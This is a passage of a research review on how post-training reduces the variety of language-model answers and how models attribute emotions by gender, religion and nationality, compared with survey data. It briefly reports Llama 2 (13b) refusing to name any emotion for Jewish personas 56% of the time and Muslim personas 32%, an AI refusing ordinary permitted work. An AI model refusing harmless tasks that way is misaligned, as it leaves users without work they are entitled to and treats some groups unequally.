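If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power changes their odds. The power is above 1 whenever α is positive. If α equals β, the power is 2, which squares the odds. If "lonely" starts at 87% and the other answer at 13%, the odds of "lonely" are about 6.7 to 1. Squaring them gives about 45 to 1, which raises "lonely" to 98%.

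The raters in this calculation have no opinion about the group and only need to slightly prefer the answer that sounds like what they usually read. Their preference has the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5, so in this simple case a user could undo it by setting the temperature to 2. This would not work against the far more extreme probabilities that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

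### Do raters favour familiar text?

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then used two large base models to compute how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

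This is good evidence for a preference, but some of it may be a preference for clarity rather than familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably also more predictable. The estimates also use the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so we can't divide 0.57 by β to calculate how much a particular assistant's answers narrowed.

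Other evidence suggests that ratings are not the main cause in every model. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their assistant versions on five tasks like the A and B test. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested percentages. The assistant version had a larger error in all three families. One of the assistants was a Mistral model, whose error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Its developer describes its post-training as fine-tuning on examples, without training on human ratings.

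Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of post-training. They asked every version to write short stories, then measured how surprising a base model from the other family found each token. OLMo-2's stories became 9.2% less surprising after fine-tuning on examples, and Zephyr's 24.9%. After preference tuning the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so the drop came almost entirely before any ratings. (By another measure, which used each family's own trained model as the reader, the stories continued to become more familiar during preference tuning.)

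They also had each version judge which of two stories was better. If the models had learned from human preferences to prefer predictable stories, that preference should have grown during training. It did not grow by even one percentage point in any trained judge, and the data make growth of more than about 5 points unlikely. Developers increasingly use models in place of human raters, and for these two families there is little sign that post-training makes a model a more biased rater. But the test used only ten story prompts, and a judge might treat stories differently from claims about people.

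A reward model can also favour a stereotype directly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score possible answers to questions designed to reveal social biases. Some of these questions could not be answered from the text given, and one of the options matched a stereotype. Several reward models tended to score stereotyped options highly, although the pattern varied between models. Elle found no evidence that adding instructions to the prompt steered the models away from their biases. These reward models are now old, and companies seldom publish the ones used to train commercial assistants.

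### Which stage of post-training removes the variety

Few developers release the versions of a model between the base model and the finished assistant, but the Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, generated 16 answers per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

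The table shows how much variety changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version reasons before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
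| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and ended up with similarly varied answers, but they lost variety at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. All of Think's example answers came from two other language models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This fits the results of Springer and colleagues, because two models can provide only a narrow range of answers. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct from an early version of Think.

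In OLMo-2, an older model from the same institute, the loss was more gradual. On the percentage tasks of Jang and colleagues, its error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, to 0.41 after preference tuning and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further next-token training did not raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more tokens than its base model, scored slightly better than the base model.

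Losing variety can be an improvement. A base model gives many wrong answers to a maths problem, and removing them makes its answers less varied. For tasks where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained among the correct ones. It was less than 10% for one set of programming problems, about 60% for maths and 83% for a test of following precise instructions. Nobody can sort answers about a stranger's feelings this way, so we can't tell how much of the variety lost there was mistakes. But removing errors is unlikely to explain why Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics.

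The final models' stories used a wider range of words than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning. A user who gets two differently worded accounts of a widow's grief may not notice that they are the same account. Taking the most common of 16 answers usually improves accuracy, but it made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because the models had settled on the misconception. Similarly, if the typical answer about someone's feelings is wrong, asking again will not help much.

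The RL-Zero versions, which had less post-training, kept most of their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. Telling Think to answer without reasoning lowered its accuracy and restored almost none of its variety.

### Training towards one side

A model's narrow default answer would matter less if a user could easily change it, for example by adding that a particular woman tends to get angry rather than sad. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether post-training also weakens a model's ability to adjust its answer to such details.

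The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values. For each of six pairs of opposite values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side or the other. They then tested the models on other questions, including some on topics that weren't in the training data.

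The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. They also gradually stopped following instructions to answer from the other side, which they had done well at the start. With enough training, they picked the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which of the two answers expressed the other side. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to answer from the other side lasted longer but eventually declined.

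Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama models a short set of practice questions about which answer matched which side. The models' ability to follow either instruction rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default changed little. The models could therefore recover the ability, though the practice questions closely resembled the test.

The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas companies train assistants on many goals at once. The experiment shows that the same cause can narrow a model's default answers and make it less responsive to instructions, but it doesn't show how far this has happened in any assistant people use. If it has happened for emotions, a persona prompt describing an unusual person would have less effect than it should.

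The same paper proposes a remedy, which is to choose the proportions in advance. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from it. In the best solution, the odds of a view are a compromise between the odds that reward training alone would produce and the odds in the target:

odds = (reward-trained odds)^(1 − a) × (target odds)^a

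where a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strong the penalty is. Suppose that reward training alone would raise "lonely" to 98% and the target is the true 30%. With a at 0.5, the model would still answer "lonely" 81% of the time. With a at 0.9, the figure would be 40%. So the penalty has to be strong to overcome a very lopsided model. In a preliminary test on a small Llama model, the proportions did move towards the target. Somebody still has to supply that target, and for feelings the obvious source is a survey of the group.

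### Many personas, similar answers

Researchers who simulate a population often try to get variety by writing many detailed personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight post-trained models each play 1,144 personas with up to 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics, hobbies and the strength of certain personality traits. The models answered a standard 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the team compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people.

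One measure estimates the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ. It was 14.4 for people, but between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The simulated people also formed tighter clusters than the real ones. One model gave the neutral answer, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost 84% of the time. Adding more personas barely helped.

The models that followed their instructions most closely produced the most extreme populations. In five models, the trait levels in the prompts and in the answers had a correlation above 0.9, and personas described as high in a trait differed from those described as low by 8 to 14 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues note that human groups usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because people selected for very high or very low scores would also differ by much more than 0.5. But at 8 standard deviations,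 the members of each group are nearly identical compared with the distance between the groups, while real people who score high on a trait still differ a good deal from one another.

The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave more varied answers than people did, but most were unlike anything the real people gave, and it followed its personas poorly. As with temperature, more variety does not necessarily make answers more human.

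The study doesn't show that post-training caused the clustering, because it included no base models. Models given extra training for role-play covered less of the human range, although for one of them three other measures moved closer to the human figures. The clustering also did not always follow group stereotypes. On a set of moral questions, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the differences in any model's answers.

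### Emulation and estimation

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on simulated opinions has given conflicting results partly because it has mixed up two tasks. In emulation, a model repeatedly answers as one member of a group, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states what share of the group would give each answer.

The comparison of the two tasks used 59 questions from a Pew Research Center survey about economic inequality, conducted in the United States in September 2019. Each question had four possible answers. The models tested were three base models and the post-trained version of each. They answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

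For emulation, each model answered each question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the four options. The base models continued a mock interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to simulate a participant and ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Another language model then matched the answers to the four options. It agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 answers, and about a fifth of the base models' answers were unusable.

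The errors below are Wasserstein distances from the survey, measured in answer options, so 0 would be a perfect match. The last column shows the differences between the six groups relative to the real differences, so 1 would be correct.

| Model | Error in emulation | Error in estimation | Size of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.70 | 0.42 | 2.24 |
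| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.57 | 0.60 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.64 | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.27 | not tested |
| Equal share for every option | 0.58 | 0.58 | not applicable |

In every pair, the base model was better at emulation than the post-trained model. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than a uniform guess of 25% for each option. Post-trained models were better at estimation, except that the two smallest models were about equally poor.

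Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and post-trained models doubled them. Base models were also more accurate about which groups were far apart, with a correlation to the real pattern of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models.

A single mechanism can explain why post-training makes members of a group more alike and groups more different. Suppose that a base model answers "sad" for 60% of women and 45% of men. Squaring the odds gives 69% and 40%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 29. At a temperature of 0, the model would answer "sad" for every woman and for no men, as Llama-2-7b did in the argument example. Squaring can also shrink a gap. If the base figures were 87% and 80%, they would become 98% and 94%. The doubling in the survey therefore probably depends on groups having different most common answers, as Democrats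 and Republicans likely do on economic questions.

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which post-training selects a single Assistant character. A model asked to answer as a Democrat would then be playing the Assistant playing a Democrat, and its answers would lose some variety as a result. They acknowledge that a general loss of randomness could explain the results without this character.

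The prompts may also have contributed. The post-trained models had to give "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which is close to asking for the typical answer. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models still had larger errors than the base models when the instruction was to reflect the full range of opinion among Americans in general.

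These results may not apply to feelings, because all 59 questions were about economics, where party loyalty matters a great deal. Sadness after an argument may not divide people in the same way. The survey is from 2019, but the models also learned from text written years later, so some of their apparent errors may reflect real changes of opinion. The emulation models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those, and most users can't choose a base model as a remedy.

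### Asking for the whole distribution

Any user can ask a model what share of people would give each answer. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 other Pew questions. In the usual method, the model answered each question once as each of 100 personas, and 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the survey. When the model stated the percentages for the public directly, the figure was 22%.

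They also repeated some of the persona prompts 50 times, and in 57% of cases the model gave the same answer every time. A person asked the same question 50 times would probably be consistent too, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is a mistake to treat one persona as representative of everyone who fits its description. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the error by 21%, because the model gave different answers to different versions.

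Zhang and colleagues use the same idea for open-ended answers. They prompt the model for, say, five responses with a probability for each, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. A user who asks how someone feels might get "sad, 50%; angry, 30%; relieved, 10%", which at least shows that "sad" is not the only plausible answer.

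Some researchers need one answer per simulated person, with the answers occurring in the right proportions. For this, Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes prompting the model to write a random string of characters and then derive its choice from the string. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the choices came close to random sampling. A similar attempt by Jang and colleagues failed with GPT-4o because the "random" number the model used in an intermediate step was not random either.

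None of these prompts corrects the proportions the model learned from text. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, and the average result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. That is a success if the aim is to recover the learned proportions. In the loneliness example, recovering them would bring the answer down from 98% to 87%, but only 30% of the members are lonely. Asking directly what share of the group is lonely may do better, because the model can then use any survey results in its training text, as it probably did for some of the Pew questions. If nobody has surveyed the group about that feeling, the model has to estimate the share from the same texts that produced the 87%.

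## What models say when asked to name a person's emotion

The argument that made a man angry and a woman sad, according to Llama-2-7b, was one of several thousand events that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave to five models in early 2024. The models had been released in 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' answers depended on gender, and whether any differences matched what men and women had reported in a survey. The answers clearly depended on gender. The comparison with people's reports is harder to interpret because of how the survey collected them.

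### Anger for men, sadness for women

The events came from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), the 1990s survey that includes the argument. After removing blank responses, the researchers had 7,586 events, a little over half of them from women. The models were Mistral-7b, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model answered every event six times, once as a man and once as a woman with each of three persona prompts, for a total of 227,580 answers across the five models. The researchers discarded answers longer than one word and merged variants such as "sad" and "sadness". That left 212,936 answers, made up of 471 different words.

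Both personas received the same events, so the differences below come from the persona and not from what had happened to people.

| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

In 53% of the cases where the models answered anger for a man, they also answered anger for a woman. In the other cases, they often answered sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal for the woman. If the 53% compares answers from the same model to the same prompt, it amounts to about 6,980 answers, nearly all of the 7,042 times the models answered anger for a woman. In that case, they almost never answered anger for only the woman, but answered it for only the man about 6,200 times.

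The size of the effect varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Anger: answers as a man per answer as a woman | Sadness: answers as a woman per answer as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7b) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 (13b) | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (70b) | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The largest Llama 2 model gave the most lopsided answers, so greater size did not make models in that family fairer. GPT-4 answered "sadness" about equally often for men and women, but "anger" nearly twice as often for men. These ratios come from greedy decoding, which can turn a small difference in probability into a different answer.

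For the six emotions in the first table, the difference between women and men went in the same direction in all five models. The results for shame and guilt were mixed. The smallest Llama 2 model gave shame more often to women and guilt more often to men, while the largest did the opposite. Plausibly, the stereotypes about who feels ashamed or guilty are weaker or less consistent than those about anger and sadness.

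### Comparing the answers with people's reports

To compare the model's answers with the respondents' own labels, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues changed the task so that the model had to choose one of the survey's seven emotions: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust, guilt or shame. They scored only Llama 2 (13b) because, they said, all the models showed the same patterns.

The researchers used two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall for anger is the share of the events respondents labelled anger that the model also labelled anger. Precision for anger is the share of the model's anger answers that matched the respondent's label. A model that answered "anger" to everything would have perfect recall for anger but very poor precision.

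| Measure | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, recall | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Anger, precision | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Sadness, recall | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sadness, precision | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Suppose there are 700 events, 100 for each emotion. When answering as a man, the model would correctly label 93 anger events, but would also answer "anger" for about 89 events that respondents had labelled as something else. When answering as a woman, it would correctly label only 49 anger events and wrongly label about 11 others as anger. For sadness, the model would get 98 events right as a woman and wrongly label about 115 others as sadness, compared with 88 right and about 16 wrongly labelled as a man.

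A model that agreed with every respondent would answer anger for 14% of these events and sadness for another 14%. The tested model answered anger for 26% when answering as a man and 9% as a woman, and sadness for 15% as a man and 30% as a woman. Its rate of sadness for men was about right, and its errors were mainly too much anger for men and too much sadness and too little anger for women.

Average recall across all seven emotions is about 70% as a man and 65% as a woman. For comparison, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) analysed a similar collection of 1,001 event descriptions. Five readers had tried to identify the writer's emotion from the same seven options, with the emotion word removed and without knowing the writer's gender. They were wrong 27.8% of the time about men's events and 23.6% about women's.

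People also name the wrong emotion about once in four attempts, because a sentence about an event often fits several emotions. Llama 2 (13b) did somewhat worse, though on different events. Its errors changed direction with the persona, which is more remarkable than its overall error rate.

The difficulty remains with longer and more natural text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 Americans to submit their own social media posts and mark which of 27 emotions they had expressed. Other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then marked the same 729 posts.

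| Who marked the posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The models did better overall, but only because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. When a model named an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than a reader who resembled the author. Giving the models the author's demographic details improved their answers only slightly.

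### What the survey can and cannot show

ISEAR's organisers asked for an event for each of the seven emotions, so the collection has nearly the same number of events for each, between 1,093 and 1,096 by the count in *From Anger to Joy*. A woman who is angry once a year and a man who is angry every day would each contribute one angry event. The survey therefore can't show how often women or men feel anger.

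Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the link between women and sadness does not match the lived experience of women and men. These data don't support so broad a conclusion. The comparison can show that a model mislabels particular events, but it can't rule out that women are sad more often than men.

The even design also affects precision, because precision depends on how common an emotion is in the sample. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that women experienced sad events three times as often as events of any other kind. A realistic sample would then have 300 sad events and 100 of each other kind. At the same error rates, the woman persona would correctly label 294 events as sad and wrongly label the same 115 as sad, so its precision for sadness would be 0.72 instead of 0.46. A model's tendency to choose sadness for ambiguous events could be a sensible use of a real difference,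 but a test on ISEAR would still count it as a bias.

Recall, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how common the emotion is. If women's angry events in daily life resemble those in the survey, the model would miss about half of them, however rare they were. The recall of 0.49 for anger is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the precision of 0.46 for sadness. Missing anger is also the more worrying error, because an assistant that mistakes a woman's anger for sadness may offer comfort when she wants a problem fixed.

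The researchers also don't state which events they used for each persona, such as whether they scored the woman persona only on women's events or on everyone's. In their example about the argument, both personas get a woman's event.

If the model was given everyone's events under both personas, the two columns differ only because of the persona, but the 0.49 also covers events that made men angry, so it isn't the rate at which the model recognises women's anger. If each persona was given only events from respondents of the same gender, the 0.49 is that rate, but part of the gap could arise because women and men described different kinds of events. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the readers in the collection that Smirnov and colleagues analysed found women's events easier than men's, whereas the model did worse with the female persona. The earlier totals, which come from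 identical events, show the same pattern.

Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes at all, because one event can cause several emotions, as the argument could have done. (People's reports may also follow stereotypes themselves, which the next section discusses.)

The gaps also varied by model. Llama 2 (13b) was among the more lopsided of the five, with much larger gaps in both emotions than Mistral-7b. The other models might have made the same kinds of error to a smaller extent, but the totals alone don't show how much smaller.

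Finally, the persona prompts were close to instructions to generalise, for instance by requiring answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". A control prompt that only mentioned the person's gender, or left it out, would have shown how much of the effect came from this instruction.

### Religion and nationality

The same method works for any named group, and *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) applied it to religion. The 19 personas were devout, practising and cultural versions of Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, plus one non-religious person. Seven models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, produced about three million answers about the ISEAR events.

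For Buddhists, every model tended to answer "compassion", whatever the person's level of observance. Some of the other answers were not emotions. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa", the principle of non-violence, while the newer Llama 3 models often answered "krodha", which means wrath. For Jews, Llama 3 (8b) often answered "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, but the word was not among the 70b version's 25 most common answers.

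If the models had learned something stable about how Hindus feel, two generations from the same company should have given similar answers, but one settled on non-violence and the other on wrath. It seems more likely that the label "Hindu" led each model to words from texts about Hinduism, and that small differences in training determined which word came first. A Hindu student whose friend has let her down would probably say she was hurt or angry, like anyone else.

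Llama 2 (13b) also refused to name an emotion for Jewish personas 56% of the time and for Muslim personas 32% of the time, compared with 6% for Catholic personas and almost never for the non-religious persona. Developers presumably meant to prevent offensive output, but the model often ended up attributing no emotion to Jewish personas. Llama 3 (70b) almost never refused, and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o also attributed similar emotions to all the religious groups except Buddhists.

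ISEAR records its respondents' religion, but this study did not compare the models' answers with the respondents' emotion labels. The results show that the models' answers differed by religion, but not how accurate those answers were for believers.

*From Anger to Joy* compared the emotions that models attribute to people of different nationalities. It had four small models, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, answer as people from 110 countries, 22 from each of five United Nations regions. When the models could name any emotion, they attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy to Africans, and embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans.

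The models often justified their answers with generalizations about culture. For the event "Heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", Llama3.2-3B answered shame for a Chinese person and referred to Confucian values. For an Indian, it answered frustration and mentioned cultural and family expectations. For an American, it answered anxiety because the quarrel might damage the relationship, and did not mention American culture. This fits the pattern in which writers use culture to explain how foreigners behave, but use the situation to explain how people like themselves behave.

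Respondents' labels were available for only 16 of the 110 countries. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among those countries, averaged over the four models, when the models had to choose from the seven emotions:

| Emotion | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.85 (Australia) | 0.98 (Zambia) |
| Sadness | 0.75 (China) | 0.95 (Austria) |
| Anger | 0.33 (Sweden) | 0.66 (Malawi) |
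| Disgust | 0.31 (Zambia) | 0.70 (Spain) |
| Shame | 0.20 (Australia, USA) | 0.65 (Malawi) |

The study takes the high figures as a sign that models handle joy and sadness reliably. This is reasonable for joy, which is the only pleasant emotion on the list and is hard to confuse with the others. But accuracy on events that people labelled sad is recall, and a model can get high recall by answering "sadness" too often. When answering as a woman, Llama 2 (13b) had a recall of 0.98 for sadness, but more than half of its "sadness" answers were wrong.

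The differences between countries are also hard to attribute to nationality, because the Swedes and the Malawians in the survey described different events, and some descriptions are clearer than others. Separating the two causes would require scoring the same events without a nationality in the prompt.

The study also added gender to the nationality. Accuracy on anger went up for men, and accuracy on sadness and fear went up for women, as one would expect if gender made the models give the stereotyped answer more often. But adding "male" raised accuracy on anger by exactly 0.05 in 15 of the 16 countries, which looks odd because groups of real respondents from Bulgaria, India and Brazil should differ more than that. These results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

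### Newer models

Two studies published in 2026 tested more recent models, with apparently opposite results.

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 written descriptions of photographs, each covering a person, a setting and an activity. They made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, were then given a list of 26 emotions and chose the ones the person was most likely to feel. The models did not have to role-play as the person.

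Of the researchers' 155 comparisons between men and women, four passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About eight would pass by chance if there were no differences at all, so the results seem too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that three of the six models were biased on at least one emotion. None of the four concerned anger or sadness, and GPT-5 mini had no significant differences. The test would have missed small effects, partly because it treated the paired descriptions as unrelated samples, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in Llama 2.

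In the second study, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, the models did play a person. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano to pretend to be one of 12 people, who differed only in race, gender and age. The models read 600 news headlines, half of them false, and rated their reaction on six scales, such as calm to angry and fearless to fearful. The researchers ran each prompt six times with the options in different orders and kept only answers that appeared at least four times, so that the order would not decide the answer.

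In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black persona more negative feelings. The pattern persisted for headlines unrelated to race. Female personas also mostly got more negative feelings than male ones. When the prompt stated that a false headline was false, the answers of three of the four models became much more positive, but the differences between personas remained.

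These studies differ in too many ways to show why only one found a gap. The photograph descriptions give more detail about the person's situation, so there is less reason for a model's answer to depend on gender. They also concern somebody else, whereas "pretend you are" prompts focus on the identity the model is told to adopt. Testing the same models on the same events in both formats would show which difference matters.

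Neither study used people's own reports. Real Black and White Americans may well react differently to the same news, but AlDahoul and colleagues did not ask any. Herbert and colleagues compared each model only with itself, so a model could treat men and women identically and still be wrong about both. Something close to this happened when they trained Mistral-7B to ignore gender. The detectable differences disappeared, but the trained model no longer answered "anger" for anyone.

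Nobody knows how well a current model would do on the test given to Llama 2 (13b). Its precision and recall from early 2024 are still the main figures for gender, and those for nationality come from small models released by 2024. AlDahoul and colleagues chose small, inexpensive models too. A new test would need new events, because those in ISEAR have been public for many years and a recent model may have learned some of the answers.

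### Predicting life satisfaction

Much more evidence exists on how models' answers compare with people's reports of life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of their life rather than an emotion at a particular moment. The models also received far more information than a group label.

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, profiles of 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and asked the models to predict each respondent's rating. The profiles covered income, health, education, beliefs and other subjects.

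The language models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 points for linear regression, a standard statistical method. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other respondents' ratings from the same survey, and the language models were not. All the methods made their largest errors for people with low satisfaction, the people a government or charity would most want to find.

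The models also overestimated the effects of unemployment and poor health on life satisfaction, and most of them gave education far more weight than it had in the survey. They underestimated the importance of income and of feeling free to make one's own choices. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce what people often write, for instance that education leads to success. If so, their predictions would match common opinion better than they match the respondents' answers.

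*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, describes an experiment on this explanation. The researchers gave the models fake papers about pairs of absurd experiences, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. The fake papers linked one experience in each pair to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower. The models then made predictions for people with new experiences whose wording fell between the two.

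In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from one experience to the other. Claude's predictions barely changed. The researchers conclude that models treat similar wording as similar meaning. But a person who knew nothing else about unicorn voices would probably guess the same way, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models fill gaps in their knowledge than of a lack of understanding.

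The models' predictions barely differed between countries. After accounting for respondents' circumstances, the survey's national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models missed this even though the profiles named the country. The models made people from different countries too similar here, although they had given them different emotions in another kind of test. A country's name seems to help a model only where people have written a lot about how that country differs.

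In a follow-up study, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) examined how much people's well-being ratings vary. Six 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted the ratings of 93,901 respondents in 66 countries. Within an income group, people's actual ratings had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.17 points. The average for the models' predictions was between 0.86 and 1.64 points, which is 24% to 60% lower.

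All six models correctly predicted higher satisfaction for people with higher incomes, but overstated how steeply satisfaction rises with income by 10% to 31%. Their predictions also correctly varied more among poorer people, whose real ratings differ more from one another. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, this difference in variation hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5, so the model must have based it on other details, such as people's jobs and whether they had gone without food or medicine.

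The narrow spread is not in itself a sign of stereotyping. The prompt asked for the rating each person would "most likely" give, and best guesses vary less than the things they predict. If a profile accounts for a quarter of the variance in people's ratings, the best possible predictions have half the standard deviation of the ratings. Powdthavee found that linear regression also narrowed the spread.

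Treating the 93,901 predictions as if they were 93,901 people would be a mistake. Two respondents with the same job, income and health can rate their lives 3 and 9. If a model can't distinguish their profiles, it is reasonable to predict something like 6 for both, which limits the error to three points for each person. But those two predictions don't show that one person is dissatisfied and the other very satisfied.

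## Why people's own accounts of their feelings also follow stereotypes

The tests of models described so far treat people's own answers as correct. But people filling in a questionnaire have heard the same generalisations about women, men or widowers as everyone else, and may use them to work out how they usually feel. A model's stereotyped answer could then match what a group's members say about themselves and still be wrong about what they felt at the time.

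Researchers test for this by comparing two kinds of report from the same people. A momentary report is a person's rating of a feeling during or just after an event. A global self-description is a person's summary, from memory, of how they generally feel.

### A week of conversations

Barrett, Robin and colleagues (1998), in *Are Women the "More Emotional" Sex?*, collected both kinds from students at two American universities. The students first filled in questionnaires with statements such as "I often feel tense and jittery". For the next seven days, they completed a short form after every social interaction of at least ten minutes, within 15 minutes of its end if possible. On the form, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they had felt emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, how intense their emotions had been and how much they had expressed them.

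Of the 104 students who started, 15 dropped out, and the researchers excluded 19 who had filled in more than a quarter of their forms from memory. That left 42 women and 28 men, 66 of whom had completed every questionnaire. The analysis covered 1,559 one-on-one interactions.

| Measure | Women | Men | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: intensity of emotions | 3.98 | 3.42 | yes |
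| General: anxiety | 17.48 | 13.71 | yes |
| General: sadness | 19.63 | 16.25 | yes |
| General: positive emotion | 22.56 | 17.71 | yes |
| General: hostility | 16.85 | 15.36 | no |
| Momentary: happy | 3.22 | 3.20 | no |
| Momentary: sad | 1.57 | 1.47 | no |
| Momentary: angry | 1.45 | 1.54 | no |
| Momentary: intensity of emotions | 3.48 | 3.18 | yes |
| Momentary: expression of emotions | 3.33 | 2.87 | yes |

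When describing themselves in general, the women said they were sadder, more anxious and also happier than the men did. But just after a conversation, the two groups reported nearly the same happiness and did not differ reliably in sadness or anger. The general self-descriptions did not follow every stereotype. The women rated themselves slightly more hostile than the men did, although people usually associate anger with men.

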